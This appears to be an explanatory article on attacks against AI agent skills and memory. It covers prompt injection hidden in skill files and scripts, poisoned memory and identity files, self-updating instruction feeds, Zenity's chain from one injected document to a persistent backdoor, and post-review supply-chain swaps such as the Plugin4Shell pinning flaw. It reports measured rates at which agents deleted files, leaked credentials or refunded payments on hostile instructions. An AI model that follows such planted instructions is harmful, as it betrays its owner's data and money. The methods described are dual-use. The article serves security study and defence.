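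Seventy-six of the combinations use instructions that no agent should ever carry out, such as deleting the whole file system or sending phishing emails to every contact. The researchers disguised some of these as good practice. One Python skill, for instance, includes ransomware as the seventh item in a list of sensible coding principles. The other 126 combinations use instructions that could be legitimate, such as backing up a document to a server.

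The models date from late 2025 and ran in their makers' own programming agents, so the results do not describe OpenClaw or current models. For the plainly harmful instructions, Schmotz and colleagues recorded these rates:

| Model | Carried out in a single attempt | Carried out at least once with the instruction in five different places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
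| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Haiku's rate could fall slightly despite more attempts because the second column covers fewer instructions than the first. For most of the other models, moving the same instruction elsewhere in the file gave the attacker a much better chance of success. Changing the user's task made little difference. An attacker can test several positions before publishing, so the single-attempt rates probably understate the danger.

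Model size didn't predict safety here, since Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku, did best. But Haiku did much worse on the ambiguous instructions, carrying out 41% of them. That was still the lowest rate of any model, and Gemini 3 Flash carried out 79%. A model that recognises ransomware can still send a confidential file to a stranger because the skill describes the transfer as a backup.

Putting the harmful action in a bundled script made the attack more effective. Agents carried out 71.8% of the ambiguous attacks when they were in scripts, compared with 53.8% when the same kind of instruction appeared as text. For plainly harmful attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. Agents often ran the script without checking it, which the skill format allows.

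### Why "upload the report" can be honest or hostile

Suppose a consultant's skill ends with an instruction to upload the finished report to a particular server. This could be a service or a theft, depending on who owns the server. Even if the consultant owns it, uploading a report that contains medical records may be a serious mistake, though not a theft. The instruction is worded the same way in every case, so a filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish them.

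Schmotz and colleagues take this idea from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is proper. These norms cover who sends what to whom, and under what conditions. To judge the upload, an agent has to establish who controls the destination, what the file contains and whether its owner has authorised the transfer. The agent can't rely on SKILL.md for this, because a dishonest author would describe the server as approved.

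*Skill-Inject* therefore includes tests in which the owner has supplied the answer. For each ambiguous instruction, the researchers wrote one policy that allows the action and another that forbids it, and placed one or the other in the system prompt. An agent that understood its instructions would always carry out the action under the first policy and never under the second. The averages for GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-mini were nowhere near that:

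| Owner's policy | Carried out, hostile text in the body only | Carried out, with an added sentence in the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Forbids the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Allows the action | 43.1% | 50.1% |

When the hostile text was only in the body, forbidding uploads roughly halved the upload rate, so a warning is worth having, but the agents still disobeyed it a quarter of the time. They were also slightly less likely to upload a file when the policy allowed it than when there was no policy, perhaps because any mention of file transfers in the system prompt makes a cautious model less likely to make them. Warnings helped with Sonnet 4.5 but made little difference to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

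The added sentence in the description reduced the difference between forbidding an action and allowing it to about six percentage points. The description is already in the system prompt when the session starts, so the agent reads the attacker's version of normal practice alongside the owner's rules. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a reviewer who studies the instructions but skims the header is therefore focusing on the less important part of the file.

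Some harmful instructions don't require the agent to read or change any file that looks sensitive. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) is about skills that steer a programming agent's choice of software libraries. Developers use skills to set house style, so a preference for one library looks ordinary. The agent will apply that preference in later sessions and other projects, and the owner may not remember where it came from.

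The same ambiguity affects counts of malicious skills. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, judged 49 likely to be malicious. One of these, buy-anything, collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. A shopping skill does need a way to pay, so a reviewer would want to know where the card number goes and whether the owner agreed to each purchase. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) defines prompt injection in a skill as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose. That definition helps to identify a weather skill that reads bank statements as suspect, but it is much less useful for judging a shopping skill that asks for a card.

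### How often the agent notices

An attack can fail because the agent recognises it or because the agent never reaches the hostile step. In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) recorded the agents' suspicions as well as the harm. They added a tool to each skill that helped with the skill's normal work, but another part of the tool's code carried out an unauthorised action. The skill's description and instructions encouraged the agent to use the tool. The code does the damage, but the attack depends on the text to get the agent to run it.

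The tests used dummy files and simulated services, and covered five kinds of harm: disclosing data, altering records, making an extra business submission, deleting files and switching off an audit log. The agents ran on DeepSeek Pro, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and each got two attempts at every combination of task and harm. On 46 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, the harm occurred in at least one attempt in 69% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. On 44 tasks from *Skill-Inject*, the range was 71% to 96%. The agent often completed the user's task in the same run, so the user would have received a finished document and had no obvious reason to look further.

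In a separate comparison, the researchers tested their attack alongside two older ones on 25 tasks, with 250 runs for each. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 because they had seen it inspect added code and reject actions unrelated to the task. One of the older attacks followed *Skill-Inject*, with hostile text in the description and body and an added script. The other, SkillJect, uses the results of trial runs to refine the hostile instructions.

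| Attack | Harm in at least one of two attempts | Agent read the added code | Agent expressed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tool, from Hao and colleagues | 71.8% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Text and script, after *Skill-Inject* | 44.7% | 51.6% | 50.4% |
| SkillJect, adapted | 12.9% | 52.8% | 56.0% |

Sonnet 5.5 was suspicious of the older attacks in about half of the runs, which fits Lin and Yu's finding that a recent model could resist crude instructions. With the useful tool, it was suspicious in only one of 17 runs. The harm figures count two attempts together, so they are not directly comparable with the single-attempt rates from *Skill-Inject*. For the new attack, the single-attempt rate must lie between 36% and 72%.

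In one run, Sonnet was asked to create a calendar event. It read an added maintenance script, saw that the script would delete an unrelated file, and refused to run it, but still created the event. When the added tool checked the event's date and time zone, Sonnet ran it without reading the code, and the tool deleted the file. In another run, Sonnet rewrote a database query without using the poisoned skill, so the attack failed even though Sonnet had noticed nothing wrong. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't always mean that the agent detected the attacks.

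Hao and colleagues also used DeepSeek Pro to measure how much the wording contributed. Removing mention of the tool from the description cut the rate of harm by about 11 percentage points on both benchmarks, and removing the usage guide from the body cut it by 8 points on one and 6 on the other. The way the researchers organised the code had a larger effect than either. Even so, truthful text about a useful feature helped the attack succeed, and a search for suspicious phrases would have missed it.

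Owners could also act as a safeguard, but O'Reilly doubts that they will notice much either. He told The Stack that people stop reading permission requests by about the tenth one and just click "Allow". The agent may also give a friendly explanation, supplied by the skill, of why a dangerous step is necessary. This is his opinion, not a measured result.

O'Reilly goes further and argues that reading a skill no longer tells a cautious user what it will do, because that depends entirely on how the model interprets it. That seems too pessimistic, since anyone who reads a skill can see a line that sends files to an unfamiliar address. However, some skills show human reviewers different text from what agents receive. The effects of honest-looking text are also hard to trace afterwards. Noma Security, which sells protection for agents, argues that a company can see when a skill loads but can only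 guess which instruction led to which later action, as summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

### The shift from code to words

In Ox Security's survey from July to October 2026, 26% of flagged skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 44% sent data out, which suggests that instruction attacks now make up a large part of the problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of flagged MCP servers, which give agents access to outside tools and data, contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. It also reports that 16% of these servers ran code on installation or import, while none of the flagged skills did.

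All of these percentages are shares of the components that Ox considered suspicious. The survey also covered ordinary packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python. The magazine does not say how many skills Ox surveyed or flagged, so readers cannot work out how likely a given skill is to contain a hostile instruction. Ox also sells security products and would presumably benefit from the new model of software trust that its chief executive used the report to call for.

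The shares are still plausible. A skill could fall into both groups, so between 44% and 70% of the flagged skills contained at least one of the two kinds of instruction. In VirusTotal's data for October, 62% of the skills it classed as malicious contained harmful instructions but no malicious code, which is within that range. The two companies used different samples and definitions, so the agreement is only rough.

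The available counts across all skills are much lower. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in early 2026 and found critical security problems in 534, or 13.4%. Human reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76 of them, or 1.9%. The 49 skills in *ClawdPwned* are also 1.9% of its sample. Both counts include malware, so the share that relied on instructions alone must have been lower.

Ox found no skills that run code on installation. This is consistent with the malware wave in February, because ClawHavoc's false prerequisites did nothing until an agent or a person carried them out.

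The skill format also partly explains the zero. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, and a Python package can run code as soon as a program imports it. A skill is mainly a folder of text for an agent to read, so an attacker has fewer opportunities to run code automatically and more reason to write instructions.

Instruction attacks began before July. On 5 February, the same week Koi disclosed ClawHavoc, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described skills that changed what an agent would do the next time it ran, and others that opened remote access to the owner's machine.

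## Shared canonical texts and changes to an agent's memory

OpenClaw reloads an agent's identity and memory files, so a skill that changes one of them can affect the agent's later behaviour. An attacker only has to get a sentence into one of these files once. A shared canonical text could carry such a sentence to many agents at once. Any contributor might add it to a jointly written creed, and whoever controls a central server can add it to an instruction file hosted there.

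### Why a remembered sentence carries weight

OpenClaw loads the owner's wishes, the agent's own notes and claims the agent picked up from strangers all together, with no labels to show which has authority. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, write the context at the start of a session as

$$C_0 = W \parallel u$$

where $W$ is the stored memory, $u$ is the owner's instruction, and the bars mean that the software joins one to the other. If an agent reads a hostile email on Monday and makes a note of it, $W$ becomes a poisoned version, $W_1^*$. On Tuesday the owner asks for something unrelated, $u_b$, and the session starts from $W_1^* \parallel u_b$. The attacker needn't be involved on Tuesday at all.

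Ma and colleagues tested how much a remembered sentence affects an agent by storing a harmless writing habit in its memory, which was to add a short review of risks and assumptions to finished work. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 tasks with the habit in memory and in none without it. The count fell to zero when the user's instruction overrode the habit, and to four when a second note in memory discouraged unrequested additions. An owner can therefore overrule a bad memory, but has to know about it first. The quality of the work gave little sign of the planted habit, as the agent met 43.5% of the marking criteria with it and 46.4% without it.

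Memory also lets an attacker spread an attack over time. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Palo Alto Networks that an agent could store several harmless-looking fragments and later assemble them into instructions. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a more direct attack, which the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated on 3 February. A web page tricked the model into running a script, which added lasting instructions to the agent's future system prompts.

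### The Church of Molt

Crustafarianism, the religion of the Church of Molt, was among the things that alarmed people in Moltbook's first weeks. Fortune (2026) says it has five tenets and a guiding text, "The Book of Molt". In the church's own skill, the scripture is named the Great Book, and members write it together.

OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-openclaw-skills moltchurch* reproduces an early version of the skill, in which only the 64 "Prophets" could add to the scripture. By version 1.1.6, all 64 seats were full, and every new member had to submit a verse. In *Church of Molt*, the publisher, molteper, claimed more than 500 members and 600 verses. ClawHub showed about 2,700 downloads.

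An agent joins by running a script bundled with the skill. The script reads the agent's name from its identity files and sends the name and a first verse to the church's server. The server returns a key for submitting more verses, and the script saves the key on the owner's machine. The script then adds a section on the agent's Crustafarian identity to SOUL.md, creating the file if there isn't one, and writes a separate memory file about the initiation.

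SKILL.md mentions the verse and the key but not SOUL.md. An owner who read the instructions but not the script would not know that joining changes the file that sets out the agent's character.

The added text is mild, with tenets such as "Memory is Sacred", "Question Your Purpose" and "Serve Without Subservience". There seems to be no published test of whether these tenets alter an agent's work. They are vaguer than the writing habit in Ma and colleagues' test, so they may have less effect. Still, an owner whose agent handles the company's email might reasonably want to be asked before the agent adopts religious tenets.

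### What the registries' checkers disagreed about

Several scanners examined this skill and a reworked variant named Crustafarianism between March and June 2026:

| When (2026) | Skill | Checker | Result | Lasting changes to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Crustafarianism | agentskill.sh | 66 out of 100, 14 issues | Not among the issues |
| April | Church of Molt 1.1.6 | ClawHub's own scan | Benign, high confidence | Noted, but within the skill's purpose |
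| 3 May | Crustafarianism | ClawScan | Pass | Optional and documented |
| 10 May | Church of Molt | ClawScan | Warn | May influence future behaviour |
| 12 May | Church of Molt 1.1.6 | VirusTotal | Pass | Files listed, no "persistence mechanisms" found |
| Late May | Crustafarianism | SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | Eight findings, two of high severity | Flagged, although optional |
| June | Church of Molt | SkillSpector | Seven findings, none of high severity | Made without explicit confirmation |

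The checkers that examined the Church of Molt's join script mostly agreed about what it does, but disagreed about whether an openly religious skill may rewrite an agent's identity without asking. ClawHub's *Church of Molt* (2026) carries ClawScan's warning that future sessions may adopt the church's identity even if the user didn't intend it. Two days later, VirusTotal's audit on ClawHub's page for the same skill (2026) listed the changes to SOUL.md and the memory file but found no evidence of "persistence mechanisms".

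Both statements can be correct. In malware analysis, a persistence mechanism usually keeps an attacker's program running, as the cron jobs in the February skills did. A paragraph in SOUL.md can affect an agent for just as long, even though it isn't a program.

ClawHub's own scan had rated the skill benign in April, although that result also mentioned the changes to SOUL.md. The skill's version number was the same in April and on 12 May, so the scanner or its standards had probably changed. At some point in May, ClawHub's *Church of Molt* page also gave the skill an overall status of "Suspicious". An owner's impression would have depended on when they looked and which result they opened.

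The publisher of ClawHub's *Crustafarianism* addressed most of the objections. The skill's instructions say that the join script never writes to SOUL.md. Memory files are off by default, a preview shows what joining would do, and the agent needs its owner's approval to join or to pass on the install command. According to ClawHub's audit page for *Crustafarianism* (2026), ClawScan passed the skill but found that the preview creates a folder, although it is described as changing nothing.

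SkillSpector rated this version more severely than the original. ClawHub's security page for *Crustafarianism* lists two high-severity findings from SkillSpector. One was for a description that understated what the join script does. The other, for "credential access", flagged the lines that tell the owner where the script saves the key. SkillSpector rated the original's undisclosed change to SOUL.md as only medium, according to ClawHub's later security page for *Church of Molt*. The pattern-matching scan on agentskill.sh's *crustafarianism* (2026) had a similar problem, since three of its five medium-severity issues were mentions of the same key file. A publisher could improve these results by disclosing less, so the scans create a bad incentive.

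Antivirus programs are little help here. All 66 vendors on VirusTotal found the original clean, as did all 62 that checked the variant. A third skill, ClawHub's *Crustafarian*, tells agents to keep broad memories that nobody can delete and to carry them across sessions. All 59 vendors that checked it found it clean too.

ClawScan's "Warn" is the fairest verdict on version 1.1.6. There is no sign that its author meant harm, and the changes are easy to undo, but an owner can't agree to a change that SKILL.md doesn't mention.

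### JesusCrust and the scripture

According to the church's website, a contributor called JesusCrust submitted web-attack strings as scripture, the site's escaping made them harmless, and they stayed in the Great Book.

In a typical attack of this kind, the attacker enters code into a form so that the site will copy it into a web page and visitors' browsers will run it. Escaping replaces characters that mark code, such as angle brackets, with sequences that display them, so the browser shows the code as text instead of running it. If the church's account is right, its site handled the code correctly, and visitors could read JesusCrust's verses safely.

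The story leaves out the agents that also read the scripture. The risk to them is inferred, and no documented case of an agent compromised through the scripture has come to light. The skill gives agents a command for fetching the scripture from the church's server, which would put the verses in an agent's context alongside its owner's request. A verse could ask every true believer, in plain English, to forward their owner's address book. Escaping would leave that verse unchanged because it has no angle brackets to replace, so an agent might obey text that a browser would display correctly.

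Escaping protects a browser because browsers have a fixed rule for telling code from text. Language models have no such rule, so a site cannot make a verse safe for them by replacing characters. The church could review verses for text that reads like a command, or label them as quotations from strangers. Either would help, although reviewers can miss commands, and a model may still follow one that is labelled as a quotation.

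A hostile verse would work only if the agent fetched the scripture and the model complied, and recent models often refuse crude instructions. The join script writes the church's own text to SOUL.md but doesn't copy other members' verses there, so a hostile verse would outlast the session only if it got the agent to save it. The first tenet, which instructs agents to preserve what matters, could make that easier.

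### Moltbook's self-updating instruction files

A centrally hosted instruction file has far fewer possible attackers than a scripture with hundreds of contributors, but whoever controls the file can change all of it, while each contributor to the scripture controls only one verse. Moltbook's skill told agents to fetch such a file on a timer and follow it. Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta", wrote that "we better hope" Moltbook's owner never betrays its users or has the site compromised.

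When Zenity Labs examined the file for *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, it made few demands. It described the check-in as a reminder and suggested that agents read their direct messages each time and post when they had something to share, but the next version could have contained any instructions. Even forum posts, which agents have less reason to obey, led more than 1,000 agent endpoints to open Zenity's harmless test link.

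The skill also told agents to replace their local copies of SKILL.md and HEARTBEAT.md with newer ones from Moltbook's site. An overwritten file stays on the owner's machine, and the agent keeps following it even if the site goes offline, whereas a file that is only fetched affects one visit. skills.sh's *moltbook* (2026) records that the auditing service Gen Agent Trust Hub failed one copy of the skill on 17 February because outsiders could use this mechanism to change the agent's behaviour and permissions. On the same day, the service rated another *moltbook* copy on skills.sh (2026) only medium risk for the same mechanism.

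Other checkers also had trouble choosing a grade. In March, Snyk gave a medium-risk warning on a third *moltbook* page on skills.sh (2026) because the remote files directly control the agent. VirusTotal called the skill suspicious in the text of its 12 May audit on ClawHub's *Moltbook* (2026), but the badge above the text reads "Pass". VirusTotal found no clear evidence of intentional harm in the files, and the audits describe what Moltbook could do to its subscribers, without claiming that it has done it. A single grade is hard to choose because the publisher seems honest but the mechanism would be very dangerous in other hands.

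Control of a skill's instruction file can change without the agent's owner noticing. When Meta bought Moltbook, it presumably gained control of the file, and agents already subscribed would have kept fetching it. People also copy and edit the skill. OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* reproduces a version that fetches its check-in instructions from a third party's GitHub repository. Whoever controls that repository directs the agents that use this version, and Moltbook can't protect them.

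The simplest remedy is not to subscribe. ClawScan's advice on ClawHub is to leave Moltbook out of the agent's timer unless the owner wants the agent to take part continuously, and to require approval before the agent posts or votes. An owner who wants regular visits could save a copy of the instruction file, read it and point the agent at that copy. The agent would then miss Moltbook's updates until the owner had read them.

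### From one document to a lasting backdoor

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* demonstrates how an attacker could turn a single injected instruction into lasting control. The researchers imagined an employee who runs OpenClaw on a work computer, with a recent model such as GPT-5.2, and connects it to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The attack used only OpenClaw's intended features:

1. The attacker shares a document that opens with ordinary business text and has hostile instructions further down.
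2. The agent reads the document as part of a task and follows the instructions, which add a new Telegram chat connection under the attacker's control.
3. The attacker sends requests through Telegram. In the demonstration, the agent found files on the computer, sent their contents out and deleted them.
4. The attacker has the agent create a scheduled task in Windows, which rewrites SOUL.md every two minutes. The added text tells the agent to collect further instructions from the attacker's server.

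After the fourth step, removing the Telegram connection no longer ends the attack. Cleaning SOUL.md doesn't end it either, because Windows restores the hostile text within two minutes. The researchers then had the agent install a conventional remote-control program, after which the attacker no longer needed OpenClaw.

Zenity responsibly withheld the text of the injection, but it also gave no success rate. The demonstration proves that the chain can work on an early 2026 version of OpenClaw. The rest of the chain depends on the model following the document in the second step, and the demonstration doesn't show how often that would happen.

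### How often poisoned memory works

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured attack success rates on a live OpenClaw agent running on a Mac Mini, with a working Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and ordinary files. Their 12 scenarios included refunding every recent customer, emailing a passport scan to a stranger and deleting the agent's own workspace. In most tests, they planted something in one session and sent a request that relied on it in a later one. They counted an attack as failed if the agent asked for confirmation.

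| Model | Nothing planted | Poisoned skill | Altered identity file | False memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |

On average, the harmful action went ahead in 24.6% of cases with nothing planted and in 64% to 74% with one kind of poisoning.

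A false memory makes an unusual request look routine. The researchers had the agent record that its owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded the payments without checking. Without the false record, it asked first. An altered identity file changes whom the agent trusts. The researchers added a backup address to the owner's profile, and when they asked the agent to back up its settings, it uploaded the owner's credentials to that address.

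In half of the false-memory cases, the claim was planted only in the current conversation, so the figures in that column do not measure stored memory alone. When Wang and colleagues placed the claim in the memory file, the agents carried out the harmful action in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 did so in 80% of cases with a stored claim and 40% with one from the same conversation, but it followed hostile text in a SKILL.md file only 3.3% of the time. The wording differed between these tests, but it looks as though a model can reject most hostile instructions in someone else's skill and still act on false claims in what appears to be its own memory.

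The success rates for planting the claims are less informative about outside attackers because Wang and colleagues sent their test prompts through Telegram. Owners use this kind of channel, and it is reasonable for a model to record what its owner tells it.

Ma and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the attacker controls only emails, chat posts, forum posts or marketplace listings that the agent reads during a legitimate task. In one scenario, an email suggested a routing rule for future messages. In the next session, the agent sent the owner's mail to the attacker in 12 of 15 trials when a user triggered the run and 9 of 15 when a schedule did. Each time the attack worked, the agent also completed the owner's task, so the owner would have seen nothing wrong. Across four scenarios and four models, the attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (77.5%). The researchers wrote the scenarios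 themselves and designed the attacker's claims to look worth remembering, so an average spam email would do much worse.

### Protecting memory and restoring it

An owner can make SOUL.md read-only, which would stop the church's join script from adding its section. This should cause few problems, because an agent's character rarely needs to change in the middle of a task. However, an attacker who can already run commands with the owner's permissions can usually make the file writable again, so it would be safer for a separate account to own the file. MEMORY.md is harder to lock, because the agent needs to write to it to remember new facts, such as its owner's new address.

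One compromise is to let an agent change its memory and identity files only with its owner's approval. Wang and colleagues tested a version they call file protection, which told the agent to be careful with these files and wait for approval before changing them, but did not enforce this. The share of hostile changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents could not tell the two apart.

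The result is less discouraging than it looks if the owner is there to answer, because a held update is then only delayed. But the owner would face a stream of requests, and O'Reilly's doubts about permission prompts apply here too. Attackers also design a false refund habit to look worth approving. Approval would probably work best if the agent showed the owner the exact new line and its source, and asked only about changes that could affect money, recipients or access.

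Ma and colleagues' own defence, ZoneClaw, lets the agent remember nearly anything but restricts which memories can guide it. It divides memory into a fixed policy that the owner writes, a trusted zone, and an untrusted zone for outside claims. One process reads outside content and records claims with their source, but can't take outward actions. The processes that plan and carry out tasks never read the untrusted zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted zone only if it is consistent with the owner's policy or with existing trusted content. With ZoneClaw, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials, and the agent completed the owner's task in 458.

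That is a much better tradeoff than asking about every change. However, Ma and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks, and their prototype relies on giving each process different text and tools, without enforcement by the operating system. They also report that attackers who adapted to the defence never succeeded in 30 trials, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The main concern is the gatekeeper, because an attacker who can mislead it can get a claim into trusted memory.

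Version history helps with attacks that nobody stopped. Dated copies of the workspace show the owner which line appeared in SOUL.md and when. The soul-guardian skill on Tessl, a skill directory, compares workspace files with a saved baseline and sends an alert when they differ, although Tessl had not evaluated it. This kind of comparison finds every change, including legitimate ones. If the owner saves the baseline after the poisoning, the tool will treat the hostile line as normal.

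Some protective skills also edit SOUL.md. According to ClawHub's *SecureClaw* (2026), ClawScan rated a security tool as suspicious in February, partly because the tool's edits to SOUL.md remain after the owner uninstalls it. Another scanner on ClawHub, with 54,900 downloads, adds its own rules to a global SOUL.md the first time it runs. Both have a plausible reason to do this, but an owner who then finds an unfamiliar paragraph in SOUL.md has more possible sources to consider.

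After an attack, the owner has to restore a clean copy of the agent's files, and the order of the steps matters. ClawDocs' *Skill Verification*, a guide for OpenClaw users, advises removing the skill, replacing every key the agent could reach, checking SOUL.md and reviewing scheduled tasks. In Zenity's scenario, cleaning SOUL.md is useless until the owner removes the scheduled task. To undo the Church of Molt's changes, the owner only has to delete the added section, the memory file and the saved key. A false memory from months ago is harder to undo, because the last clean copy may be older than most of what the agent has learned. The owner can then restore the old copy and lose everything the agent has learned since, or check the newer entries one by one.

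## Skills that change after they have been checked

A reviewer usually checks a skill once, before anyone installs it, but an agent may keep using it for months. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the skill changes in between, the reviewer's approval doesn't cover the text the agent now receives.

A skill can change after review in three ways. Someone can change a web page that the skill links to without changing the skill's own files. The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can release a hostile new version. Or the agent can receive files that differ from the reviewed ones and install them as the approved version.

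### A linked page that AIR rewrote

The security company AIR, which later disclosed TrojanPony, tested the linked-page method with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill's stated purpose was to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Its instructions were for the agent to set up Stitch by following an outside documentation page at an address that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's real documentation.

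Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those on skills.sh passed the skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). The scanners inspected the submitted files, which were harmless. AIR then asked the maintainers of a well-known GitHub collection, with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, to add the skill. They agreed after a few days, so the skill appeared to have the whole collection's stars. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that it told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

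AIR published the experiment on 22 June 2026 and said it had reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the emails, so the figure should reflect scripts that ran, which is a better measure of exposure than downloads. But nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure, and the company was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. *Plugin4Shell*, a later AIR disclosure, says the same experiment "seized control of over 26,000 agents", which is an exaggeration because the script only collected email addresses.

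In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reconstructed the attack from AIR's report and the traces on GitHub. On 23 September, three months after AIR went public, he found the skill's file still available in the collection. It contained no malicious line. The instructions told the agent to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", install Stitch's software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. These would be sensible instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reader would have had to know where Google hosts Stitch.

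The reconstruction confirms that the skill entered the collection and shows how it directed agents to AIR's page. GitHub has no record of how many agents then ran the script, so AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000. But The Hacker News notes that others had independently demonstrated the weakness in the scanners, and that real attackers had been hosting their payloads outside the submitted skill for months.

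Outside tools have the same problem. A skill's package can connect the agent to an MCP server. Red Hat (2026) points out that whoever runs the server can change its replies without touching the package's repository, so the change triggers no review or automated test.

### Clones that turned hostile on skills.sh

The 1.7 million installs mentioned earlier came from a campaign that copied real skills and poisoned the copies later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to the GitHub account karli-paperclip. On 2 July 2026, the operator cloned the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its genuine skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were collecting installs on skills.sh, and their files still matched the originals.

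On 11 July the operator added the same setup guide in seven places, instructing agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. On Mac and Linux, the program searched 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, AI coding tool settings and similar files.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The agent opened the guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, so staged loading hid the hostile command until then. Some skills referred the agent to another skill, which led to the guide. A reviewer who read only the first SKILL.md would have missed the command.

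The family passed 1.7 million installs by 2 August, but Zenity Labs stresses that these were not unique users. The total combines several skills, with individual counts near 300,000. If people generally installed the whole family together, it was installed closer to 300,000 times, and that figure could still include repeats. Not every installation led to a theft, because the agent also had to follow the guide or run the altered Paperclip software.

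Only six days passed between the first recorded installs and the hostile guide, so the operator was not especially patient, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* calls patience the trick behind the campaign. On the day of the change, skills.sh's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills, so most of the 1.7 million installs probably came later. The clean period helped the skills get listed, but the registry then kept promoting hostile ones for three weeks.

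The same operator's attacks were caught much faster on the Python registry PyPI. Outsiders reported one malicious package there in under two hours on 13 July and another within an hour on 20 July, while the skills stayed up for 22 days after they became malicious. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so the delay was in noticing the attack. The comparison is unusually close, because the same operator used similar malware in the same month. It suggests that far fewer people were checking skills for changes, although one campaign doesn't prove that PyPI is safer in general.

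The install command on Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* names a skill's owner and repository but no version. Someone who installed a Paperclip clone on 12 July, relying on a favourable report from 5 July, could therefore have received different files from the ones checked. TechRadar also reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks. These packages would pass any scan because they contain nothing to detect.

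An attacker can also take over a skill that people already use. According to AIR's own figures, maintainers had lost control of the repositories for 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. Such a takeover is harder for an owner to spot than a clone, because the skill keeps its original name and address.

### Plugin4Shell and the pin that nobody checked

Marketplaces try to prevent such swaps by pinning, which ties an installation to one reviewed version. Most of them rely on git, a program that records the history of a set of files. Git identifies each saved state, called a commit, by a hash calculated from its contents, so changing even one character in a file produces a different hash. A pin has to name a commit rather than a branch, because a branch is a name that usually points to the newest commit, and its contents change as the publisher adds work. Red Hat warns that software that refers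 to a branch runs whatever is on it at the time.

In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, installed plugins, which are packages that can contain both skills and MCP servers. The agents did not confirm that they had received the pinned commit. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a common format that lets one plugin work in many agents, so a single poisoned plugin could have a wide reach.

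In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack worked like this:

1. The marketplace reviewed a harmless commit and recorded its hash.
2. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository created a branch with that hash as its name and put hostile code on it.
3. The agent asked git for the pinned hash, and git could deliver the branch instead of the commit.
4. The agent reported that it had installed the pinned version.

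ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* identifies the missing step as a final check of which commit was active after the download. Gemini CLI fetched commits in a different way but lacked the same check.

Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins in the background by default. Both repeated the faulty download when a marketplace approved a new commit, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without the owner doing anything. The attack worked even on plugins that a marketplace had reviewed and pinned, so careful owners were exposed too.

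AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reported on 18 September that Microsoft had not fixed Copilot. Google had retired Gemini CLI without a fix and advised its users to move to Antigravity, a newer agent that has no such pinning system. Switching avoids the flaw, but users also lose the protection of a working pin, unless Antigravity protects plugins in some other way.

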